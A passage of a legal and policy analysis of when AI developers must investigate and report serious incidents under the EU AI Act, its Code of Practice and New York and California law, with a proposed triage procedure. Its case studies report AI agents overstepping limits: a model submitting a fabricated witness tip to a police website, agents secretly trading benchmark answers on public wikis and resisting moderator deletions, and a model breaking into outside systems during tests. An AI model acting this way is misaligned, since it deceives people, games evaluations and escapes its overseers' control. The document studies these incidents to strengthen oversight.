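The context also supports this reading. Measure 9.1 has signatories look for information about serious incidents in police reports, the media and social media, which often describe a harm before anyone knows whether a model contributed. "Serious incidents" must include possible incidents there, and it would be odd if the term had a narrower meaning in the next measure. A signatory that reports a suspicion must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and include a root cause analysis in its final report. Commitment 9 has no procedure for closing a report whose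 suspicion turned out to be wrong, but a signatory could hardly show that it was wrong without investigating.

The Code's recital on interpretation calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and an unexamined suspicion does very little to help assess or mitigate systemic risk.

There are serious objections to a purposive reading. The drafters wrote "suspect with reasonable likelihood" four times in Measure 9.3 but left it out of the investigation commitment in Measure 9.2, which suggests the omission was deliberate. The Act's definition of "serious incident" prevails over the Code, so a purposive reading cannot simply redefine the term. *Effet utile* is also a principle for interpreting law, while the Code is voluntary. Finally, the AI Office could itself investigate after receiving a report.

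These objections limit the duty but do not remove it. They are strongest against requiring a full root cause analysis of an event to which the model may have no connection, and much weaker against requiring a preliminary inquiry into whether there is a connection. Without that inquiry, the signatory cannot describe the chain of events or the evidence of its model's involvement. The Code's principle of proportionality supports dividing the work this way. A signatory with a reasonable suspicion should therefore investigate far enough to confirm or dispel it, and carry out the full analysis if the suspicion remains.

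Article 73 has less of a gap, because a provider that reports on the reasonable likelihood of a causal link must then investigate under paragraph 6, even though it has not yet proved the link.

### What police stops and drug trials suggest about evidence

American police may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion". The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective watched two men repeatedly walk past a shop and look into its window, apparently planning a robbery. He stopped and frisked them and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search and required officers to point to "specific and articulable facts". Those facts must justify the officer's actions, so a sincere hunch is not enough.

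*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) shows how little evidence may be needed. A sheriff's deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that Kansas had revoked the owner's driving licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court held that he could reasonably infer that the owner was at the wheel. It described the standard as considerably lower than a balance of probabilities, but added that further facts could dispel the suspicion, such as the driver obviously being much younger than the owner. By the same logic, if police find an active paid account for a model on an attacker's laptop, its developer may reasonably suspect that the attacker used the model. Logs showing that the account had been idle for months would dispel most of that suspicion.

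The comparison with police law has limits. In police law, reasonable suspicion permits the state to interfere with someone's liberty, so courts have good reason not to set the threshold too low. The AI standards require a company to report to an authority, which is usually a much smaller imposition. That favours a lower threshold for AI reports, but the case for caution is stronger when an investigation requires staff to read users' private conversations.

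American drug law offers a closer comparison because it concerns causation. A company testing a new drug must quickly report any serious and unexpected reaction if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this in its regulation on trial safety reports, 21 CFR 312.32, as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship". The regulation gives examples:

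- a single case of an uncommon event strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction;
- one or more cases of an event that is not usually associated with drugs but is rare among the people taking this one, such as a ruptured tendon;
- an analysis of the whole trial showing that an event is more frequent among patients who received the drug than among a comparison group.

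An AI developer could use the same kinds of evidence. One case might be enough if it has an unusual feature that points to the model, such as attack code that matches output in the developer's logs. For common harms, a single case will often prove very little. Many people have mental health crises, and some will have used a chatbot shortly beforehand by coincidence. A developer would need details of the conversation or a comparison across users to have evidence that suggests causation. The drug rule is useful mainly because it separates such evidence from the fact that one event followed another.

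### When a product may have contributed

The rules for medical devices set a lower threshold. Under 21 CFR 803.50, a manufacturer must report information from any source that "reasonably suggests" its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Both "suggests" and "may" allow for doubt. The manufacturer does not have to report if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device played no part.

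The device rule also fills a gap in the Code by making the manufacturer responsible for investigating each event and evaluating its cause. The manufacturer must supply everything "reasonably known" to it, including what it could learn by contacting the person who reported the event or by testing the device. In December 2018 Olympus Medical Systems, a Japanese maker of endoscopes, pleaded guilty in the United States over its failure to file required reports about infections connected to one of its devices, and agreed to pay $85 million.

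If the AI laws used the device standard, developers would have to report the water-supply case as soon as they found the customer's questions, unless they could show that the answers had made no difference. That standard would probably be too broad for general-purpose models. A heart valve has few functions and is involved in relatively few events, whereas hundreds of millions of people use a popular chatbot for all kinds of tasks. "May have contributed" would cover a large share of the crimes committed by people who had asked the chatbot a relevant question.

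### How long a company may look before it knows

Data protection and cybersecurity laws use higher thresholds but deal more explicitly with the period before a company is sure. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, interprets this as having a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An organisation that hears of a possible breach may first investigate for a short period, during which it does not count as aware, but it must start promptly. In one of the Board's examples, an organisation that loses a USB stick containing unencrypted personal data becomes aware when it realises the stick is missing,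 even if it cannot tell whether anyone has read the files.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied the rule strictly to Twitter after a software bug made some users' protected posts public. Staff at the American parent company had recognised a potential data breach by 3 January 2019, but they did not tell the data protection officer for several days. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, said it became aware on 7 January, and it notified the regulator on 8 January. The Commission found that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 in December 2020. An organisation therefore cannot use its own poor internal communication to justify a later date of awareness.

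The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the closest match for New York's wording. It requires a company to report within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. In its proposed rule of April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that a company may have a reasonable belief immediately if it is locked out of its systems and receives a ransom demand at the same time. In other cases, the agency said, the company may need a preliminary analysis, which should normally take "hours, not days". Technical experts, not executives, would generally carry it out.

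New York's office could sensibly adopt the same approach, because "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" allows for a short check. The approach is harder to apply to the European AI rules, which are meant to cover suspicions as well as beliefs. The GDPR gives an organisation time to move from suspicion to reasonable certainty, whereas a well-founded suspicion is already reportable under the Code. A signatory that uses the GDPR timetable because its lawyers know it well may therefore report AI incidents too late.

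### Under-reporting and over-reporting

There are no official statistics yet on how well these standards work for AI. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text in AGORA. New York's first summary is due in 2028. For now, as Fischer and Presta observe, companies largely decide what to report. The official summaries will count only reported incidents, so they will not show how many went unreported.

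Older reporting systems have serious problems with both under-reporting and over-reporting. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. These figures mostly describe doctors and hospitals, many of whom had no legal duty to report at the time, so they do not measure how manufacturers behave under a suspicion standard.

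Manufacturers can also fail to report malfunctions they know about. EndoVascular Technologies, an American company that made a device for repairing weakened arteries, pleaded guilty to ten felonies in 2003. It had reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA and failed to report another 2,628. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the company already had the information.

Over-reporting is just as well documented. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reported in 2016 that the agency's cancer-drug office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year between 2006 and 2014. In a sample they audited, only 14 per cent were informative. The FDA had tightened its definition of a suspected reaction in 2010 to discourage reports without evidence of causation, but companies evidently still preferred to send too many. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, the UK's data protection regulator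 was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to its staff, that their breach did not meet the threshold for reporting.

Suspicion is often wrong even when the person acting on it has to justify it. New York City police recorded 4.4 million street stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88 per cent ended with neither an arrest nor a summons. A federal judge found in 2013 that many of the stops had lacked reasonable suspicion, so the figure reflects misuse of the standard as much as the standard itself.

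Over-reporting is a smaller danger in frontier AI than in medicine because there are so few developers. If ten companies each sent the AI Office a mistaken report every week, it would receive about 520 a year, which would be tiresome but only a small fraction of what the FDA's cancer office handled. The draft guidance on Article 73 nevertheless treats volume as a concern, and describes the word "serious" as a filter against reports that "do not require any action or awareness" from authorities. Filtering by severity seems the better way to control numbers, because a law can limit reports to severe harms and still require little evidence that the model was responsible.

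### The circularity objection

Some triggers require a developer to know facts that only an investigation can reveal. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raises a version of this problem by asking how anyone can uniformly apply the threshold for a serious incident when an incident can be classified as serious only after the reporting process has started.

The problem is worst in the American deception category. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer may have to investigate an event before it can tell whether the event belongs in that category. They also object to requiring several contested conditions at once.

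Each added condition makes it harder to conclude that a critical safety incident occurred. Suppose a developer thinks each of three conditions is 70 per cent likely: its model used deception, no evaluation was designed to elicit that deception, and the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The developer could reasonably believe each one and still not believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. In practice the conditions will often be related, which makes the combined chance higher, but it can still be too low to support that belief.

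A "reasonable belief" standard reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Developers in New York don't have to wait until they are certain, while developers in California could argue that they haven't discovered an incident until they know it qualifies. In both states, though, the belief or discovery has to cover every condition in the definition. The European standards are less circular because they depend mainly on causation, and the harm is often visible from the start. A smaller problem with them is that some facts, such as whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, may take weeks to establish.

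Arnold and Llerena mainly propose changing what triggers a report. Developers would report events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrate a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be sufficient grounds for a report, but no longer necessary. A developer can usually recognise this kind of event on the first day. If a model escapes from a test, for example, the developer can see that security failed without a long inquiry, even if it is debatable whether the escape "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". "Unexpected" is vaguer, and a company might claim that it had expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the scope of reporting as they learn which events matter.

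They would also split the report. If a full report would interfere with containing the incident, the developer would send a simple notice first and add details once the incident was resolved or when officials asked. Authorities would have investigative powers to obtain anything missing. The EU rules already work partly this way, since Article 73 accepts an incomplete initial report and the Code lets signatories record what they do not yet know. But staging the report helps only if the developer knows it must send the first stage.

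A rule for cases of doubt is more useful for that purpose. Article 87(7) of the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway. Much of Article 73 was copied from that regulation, but it has no equivalent rule. The draft guidance fills a small part of this gap by saying that a provider should submit an initial report if it cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. The Commission could extend this approach to other uncertain facts, including the model's role. This would produce more mistaken reports, but developers would no longer benefit from staying unsure.

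New York may be able to fix its law without new legislation. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the state's new AI office may issue regulations, which could include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident. The office could probably explain what supports a reasonable belief, but it could not use regulations to remove the conditions in the statutory definition.

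### Deliberate ignorance

A company may never suspect an incident if it doesn't look for one. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by skipping them or doing them badly. The same incentive applies to investigations, because an engineer who reads the logs may find facts that oblige the company to report.

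European law deals with this mainly through the duty to keep track of serious incidents, which applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code. Under Measure 9.1, signatories also commit to reviewing outside sources and telling users and other companies how to report an incident. A signatory that ignores weeks of news coverage linking its model to a death has broken that measure, even if nobody in the company formed a suspicion. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key risk management decisions, so a decision to stop monitoring should leave a record that the AI Office can request.

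A provider of a high-risk system will also find it hard to avoid learning about serious incidents, because deployers must report the ones they identify. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It must inform the provider immediately, which under the draft guidance means within 24 hours.

The American laws are weaker on this point, because a company may avoid "discovering" an incident or "learning facts." California requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A large developer that shut down its monitoring could therefore break the law even if it discovered no incident. New York has copied this requirement, according to Wiley. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but are not subject to the framework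 requirement, and the reporting rule does not expressly require them to look for incidents.

Courts could fill part of the gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. An AI developer that ordered its staff not to open the logs of an account named in a police request might well meet this test. One that had never built adequate monitoring would not, because carelessness is not enough. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the doctrine to the state AI laws.

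California's cases on time limits for lawsuits are also relevant. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman sued drug companies over injuries she attributed to a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. The state's Supreme Court held that her time to sue began when she suspected wrongdoing, or should have, and that she could not "wait for the facts to find her". If "discovering" had the same meaning in SB 53, a developer with good grounds for suspicion would have to investigate. The analogy is plausible but far from certain, because time limits encourage people to bring claims promptly, whereas SB 53 imposes penalties. A court may hesitate to penalise a company for failing to report something it did not know.

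A developer has the best chance of escaping the rules if it starts an inquiry and stops just before finding the decisive fact. New York's wording still applies if the facts already gathered would convince a reasonable person. The Code applies if those facts make a causal link reasonably likely and the AI Office rejects the developer's claim that it didn't suspect one. Both outcomes depend on whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A company may say that its executives had formed no view, but the engineers who read the logs may have understood them. The Twitter decision and the American cybersecurity agency's proposed rule both suggest that the engineers' knowledge should be enough.

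## Finding signals and deciding to open an investigation

A signal is any information suggesting that a model may have contributed to a harm, such as an automated alert, a customer's complaint or a newspaper story. It has to reach someone who will look into it before an engineer can know anything that counts as the company's knowledge. The Code of Practice lists many places to look for signals but gives no guidance on how to get from a signal to an investigation.

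### Where signals come from

Measure 9.1 of the European Commission's safety chapter, together with the monitoring methods it borrows from Measure 3.5, covers the following sources:

- internal monitoring, including privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, records of customers who broke the terms of use, and the model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot see;
- users, through feedback, anonymous channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws);
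- downstream companies that modify the model or build products on it;
- police and media reports;
- social media and public forums, along with software repositories and known malware, where traces of a model's use may turn up;
- research papers, and joint work with academics, civil society and regulators;
- incident databases.

Signatories need only "consider" the methods in Measure 3.5, but they "will" review outside sources and "will" help third parties to report by telling them about any direct channels. A signatory could therefore justify having no bug bounty more easily than ignoring news reports.

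Internal monitoring usually has several layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and monitors that periodically search logs in bulk for problems that only show up across many conversations. People have to check the alerts, so their volume is itself a problem. Some signals never reach the developer's servers. A cloud company or a business that built an app on the model may have them instead, and if a harm is spread thinly over many people, only those people may be able to report it.

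Incident databases partly fill that gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, while the OECD's monitor scans reputable news media. Press coverage is rarely the first sign of an event, so a database that relies on it is more useful for spotting patterns across several developers than for giving early warning.

Measure 3.5 is written for models already on the market, and the Code defines post-market monitoring as starting when a model is released. But Commitment 9 covers the whole lifecycle, and several of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during their own tests. Measure 9.1 refers to the methods in Measure 3.5 but does not expressly limit them to the period after release. The sensible reading is that signatories should also use whichever of these methods suit internal testing, particularly logging and searches of public sites.

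### What automated monitors miss

The best figures on detection come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. People reported only 13.7 per cent of the incidents in the other services.

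Part of the explanation is that almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The generative-AI services had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 in the other services. Of the generative-AI incidents that monitors detected, 11.0 per cent were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent in the other services. Human reports about the generative-AI services were false less often than the monitors' alerts, at 6.6 per cent, but were somewhat more likely to go to the wrong team first.

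Most of these incidents are service faults, not injuries. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, half involved slow or failing services and only 14.5 per cent involved bad output. The data come from one company and end before AI agents were in wide use. The 38.3 per cent is a share of detected incidents, so it leaves out those that both people and monitors missed.

The 38.3 per cent figure should therefore not be quoted as the share of serious incidents that a developer's monitors will miss. The share could well be higher for harms to people, because a failing server produces error messages that software can count, while dangerous medical advice looks like a normal response. Chen and colleagues found that users often identified incidents involving bad output. A developer that relies on its monitors and has no working route for complaints will probably miss the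 cases that matter most under the AI Act.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about a real killing, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there. Anthropic later noted that the page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

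Neither Anthropic nor the police noticed the tip when the model sent it. The police department's notification email went to spam, and the name and contact fields on the form were blank. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which gives the fullest timeline, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

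Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. The report groups the case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal and says it notified every government agency involved. It attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that when a model cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

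That explanation fits the false tip poorly. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but by its own account the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so there was no clear restriction to work around. Anthropic's more specific explanation, that Claude appears to have been producing example content for the task, is more convincing. If it is right, the false tip seems to reflect the test's poor design as much as the model's bad behavior.

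The detection failure had a different cause. Anthropic had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones, including those involving random web pages, until last. Starting with the cybersecurity tests was reasonable, since Claude had broken into real organisations during some of them. But Anthropic was wrong to treat a test as low-risk because its task was harmless, even though the model had live internet access and permission to fill in forms.

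The nine days between discovery and disclosure are harder to defend. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police say it shut down the testing process on 28 September, the day it found the tip. If Anthropic knew enough to stop the test that day, it could also have warned them that a false statement was in the records of a murder case. The police needed little more than the date and text to find the statement.

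No reporting law obviously required Anthropic to move faster. The tip caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. It was arguably a near miss, since a detective who believed it might have pursued an innocent person. Commitment 9 of the Code requires developers to report to the authorities that supervise AI, but does not expressly require them to warn anyone the model has affected.

There may have been earlier signals. Novaknown, citing press reports, says Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had caught the May application at the time, Anthropic would have had a reason to check its other form-filling tests two months before the false tip. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

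### The agents on the wiki

In the OpenAI case, four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found evidence that the company's agents had been using public wikis to exchange messages. They published it on 4 September 2026. The agents were working on a web research benchmark, apparently with a time limit, and left each other answers.

Willison (2026) summarises the researchers' timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting to a dormant German wiki for software developers on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they took steps to keep their messages online while a moderator was deleting them. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a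 final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The first person known to have noticed was a volunteer or site owner with no obvious way to tell whose agents these were. Measure 9.1's reporting channels are little help to someone who doesn't know which company to contact. Monitoring public forums, one of the methods in Measure 3.5, might have worked better. The researchers compiled their evidence from the outside, and OpenAI could have run a similar search with the advantage of knowing what its agents had been doing.

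OpenAI has explained little publicly. It confirmed the incident and said it was "working on a framework" for more disclosure, according to the TechCrunch headline reproduced in SnipVote's *OpenAI confirms ‘wiki incident,’ says it’s ‘working on a framework’* (2026). The framework concerns future disclosure and leaves open when OpenAI's staff found out about the incident.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew by June, partly because visits to the wiki came from OpenAI's internet addresses just before all activity stopped. Willison is more cautious and writes that the edits stopped "presumably" because OpenAI shut the agents down. The timing makes it likely that somebody at OpenAI had noticed, but the addresses don't show who visited or what the visitors understood. The burst of activity in July suggests that whatever stopped the agents in June was incomplete.

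The lesson from this case depends on whether OpenAI knew. If it didn't, its monitoring failed for months. If it did, the monitoring worked after about six weeks, and the failure came later, when someone decided how far to investigate and whom to tell. A dated internal record of the first alert and the decision that followed would show which happened.

### From signal to investigation in four stages

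Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets out stages of triage or a test for closing a case that proves to be a false alarm. The procedure below is a proposal, not a legal requirement. It uses the responsibilities assigned in Measure 8.1 of the Code and the information called for in Measure 9.2.

| Stage | Who decides | What they write down | What justifies closing the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the signal | Whoever receives it | Time received, source, alleged harm, any model or account named | It duplicates an earlier entry, or alleges no harm and no unexpected behaviour |
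| Quick check, within hours | The triage lead on duty | Whether a listed harm or near miss is possible, whether the model could have played a part, and an order to preserve records | A specific fact rules out the harm or the model, for example that the model did not exist on the date |
| Preliminary inquiry, over a few days | The manager in charge of incidents opens it; an executive outside research and product must agree to close it | Possible explanations, searches made, what those searches could have missed, and whether a report is due | Evidence dispels the suspicion, and the searches would probably have found the model's involvement |
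| Full investigation | The executive responsible for incident response, who keeps the board's risk committee informed | Everything in Measure 9.2, including the root cause analysis | Investigators show that the model was not involved, or the incident is resolved and the final report is with the authorities |

Signals should pass the early stages easily. A quick check takes an hour or two of someone's time, but if the developer drops a real signal, the logs may be gone by the time the next one arrives. The developer should therefore order records preserved as part of the quick check, before anyone knows whether the records will be needed.

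When a signal is too weak to investigate but too plausible to drop, the triage lead can put it on a watch list with a review date and a condition for reopening it, such as a third similar complaint. The list also helps with harms that are individually minor. One report of a user feeling ill after following a chatbot's dosage advice may not justify an inquiry, but forty such reports in a month would.

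Triage staff should rank signals more by what the model was able to do than by the topic of its task. The agents on the wiki were doing web research and the model in Philadelphia was making up example tasks, so ranking by topic would put both near the bottom. Both could change things on the live internet, so they would rank much higher by access.

The choice of who may close a case is the most sensitive part. The Code's model arrangement makes executives who also run research or products responsible for the response to serious incidents. They understand the model best, but a finding against it may delay their own launch. The arrangement also has a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management and must not run research or products. If closing a preliminary inquiry requires this person's agreement, a signatory following the arrangement doesn't need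 to create a new post. The requirement will slow some closures but won't delay the start of an inquiry, because one manager can open one alone.

Written reasons are just as important, because without them nobody can tell a case that was closed after careful thought from one that was ignored. A useful entry would name the person who decided, the facts they had and the evidence that would change their mind. It would also count towards the record of key decisions under Measure 10.1. The board's risk committee could then review a sample of closed cases each quarter, including some from the first stage, where mistakes are easiest to make and hardest to notice.

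The developer must report as soon as the facts meet the legal standard of suspicion, even if that happens during the quick check. The same should apply to warning the people affected. In the Philadelphia case, the log showed that the model had sent the tip. Only the reasons remained to be investigated, and the police did not need to know them to delete the tip.

If the model did play a part in an incident, the Code counts the incident as "resolved" only when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Finding the cause is therefore not enough. When a suspicion seems unfounded, developers will be tempted to rely on a log search that found nothing.

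### A worked example

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find any problem that existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much more. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose attackers wipe a hospital's patient records and police recover a script that an AI model may have written. The developer's triage team wants to know how likely it is that its own model was involved. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no law states a percentage at which suspicion becomes reasonable.

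1. Before looking at the script, the team puts the chance of involvement at 30 per cent, based on how many people use its model for this kind of coding. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.
2. The script has unusual features that the team considers five times likelier if its model was involved than if it was not. Multiplying the odds by five gives 2.14. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds: 2.14 ÷ 3.14 is about 68 per cent.
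3. The team searches its logs and finds no match. If the search would catch 95 per cent of cases in which the model was involved, it would miss 5 per cent of them. When the model was not involved, the search always finds nothing, assuming there are no false matches. The team therefore multiplies the odds by 0.05, which gives 0.107, or about 10 per cent.
4. If the logs would catch only half of such cases, the team multiplies 2.14 by 0.5 instead. The odds are then 1.07, which is about 52 per cent.

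The same calculation can be done with counts of cases. Imagine 1,000 similar attacks, 300 of them involving the model. Say the unusual features appear in half of those 300 and a tenth of the other 700, or 150 attacks with the model and 70 without it. A search that finds 95 per cent of the 150 would miss seven or eight, so the model was involved in roughly one in ten of the attacks that still have no match. A search that finds only half would miss 75, so the model was involved in just over half of the attacks with no match.

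In both versions the team could truthfully write "we searched the logs and found nothing". At 10 per cent, it would be reasonable to close the inquiry or move it to the watch list. At 52 per cent, the team has made little progress and should look elsewhere, for example by asking downstream companies to check their own records. At 68 per cent, if the harm is a listed one, the developer very probably has a reportable suspicion and can't delay the report in the hope that the log search will lower the figure.

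The least reliable figure is the 95 per cent, because companies rarely know how complete their searches are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one incomplete search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and identified three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case in the missing set.

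It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe. If that result is complete, the original search had caught three of the four. In the hospital example, a search with that success rate would leave the probability at 35 per cent, far too high to close the inquiry. Four cases are too few to measure a success rate reliably, but enough to cast doubt on an untested claim of 95 per cent.

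A developer can test its search by hiding known examples in the logs and counting how many the search finds. Anthropic did something similar when its second search found all four known cases again. A developer learns little from this test about records the search never covered, such as conversations held by another company or already deleted, but its estimate of the share of cases it catches should account for them. If a fifth of the relevant conversations are missing, a search of the rest can catch at most about 80 per cent of cases.

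The arithmetic is also easy to abuse. A team that wants to close the hospital case could start at 10 per cent instead of 30, and the script would then raise the probability to only 36 per cent. A team could also convince itself of a high probability by counting the same evidence more than once, for instance by treating a police statement and five news stories based on it as six separate pieces of evidence. The first kind of manipulation is harder if the team writes down the starting estimate and the expected success rate before anyone runs the search, because a reviewer can then see whether the numbers changed once the result was known.

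## What must be reported by when

Once a developer has a reportable suspicion, it has between 24 hours and 15 days to tell an authority. The length of this period depends on which law applies, how serious the harm is and what the developer must know before the period starts.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
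| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Code of Practice, updates | Incident still unresolved | At least every four weeks | The initial report |
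| Code of Practice, final report | Incident resolved | 60 days | Resolution |
| Article 55(1)(c) alone | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not stated |
| Article 73 | Infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | Immediately, and within 2 days | Awareness of the incident |
| Article 73 | Death | Immediately, and within 10 days | Awareness of the incident |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | Immediately, and within 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
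| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Apparently 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| New York and California, emergencies | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger |

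A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Illinois also appears to have a 24-hour emergency rule.

The Code requires companies that have signed it to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. These deadlines do not bind other companies, though a company that has not signed would find it hard to defend taking much longer. Press reports often attribute the deadlines to the AI Act. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote in September that Article 55 requires reports within those periods.

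A signatory has two days to report a wrecked power station but ten to report a death. This pattern comes from the EU's medical device rules, which allow two days for a serious public health threat, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents. The deadline for public threats is probably shorter because they may still be spreading, so an early warning can prevent more harm.

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the American emergency rule requires a developer to alert whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer must still report to the state's AI office within 72 hours. The emergency rule has a stricter trigger than the ordinary one, because it applies only when a developer "discovers" that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. A reasonable belief is enough for the 72-hour report but perhaps not for the 24-hour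 one, although waiting for certainty does the most damage in an emergency.

### When the deadline starts to run

Under the European Commission's Code, reporting deadlines run from the day signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", not from the date of the harm. This is sensible because developers often learn of an incident late. For example, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

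Measure 9.3 requires a signatory to report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model played a role in a serious incident, but the days to report run from when it becomes aware of that role. Taken literally, this gives a signatory with only a reasonable suspicion a duty to report but no deadline. The better reading is that the days run from when the suspicion becomes reasonable, because otherwise the reference to suspicion would have very little effect. A company could support the literal reading with the stricter meaning of awareness under the GDPR, but a cautious signatory should count from reasonable suspicion.

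Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a power company using a system learns of a failure on Monday and tells the system's provider on Wednesday, two days of the reporting period may already have passed. The Act does not explain when the deployer's awareness counts instead of the provider's.

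It is also unclear whether a provider counts as aware of an incident before it knows that the AI system was responsible. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reads the deadlines as starting once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The Act's definition supports this reading, since an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it. However, the general 15-day limit applies "in any event", which suggests that it runs even while the provider is still looking for the link.

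### Same facts, different dates

Suppose that in March 2028, when the high-risk rules should apply to this kind of system, a grid-control system permanently damages a substation. Company A built the system on company B's general-purpose model, and B has signed the Code. Both learn of the damage on 1 March. On 8 March, A's engineers establish that an output from the model caused the fault and tell B.

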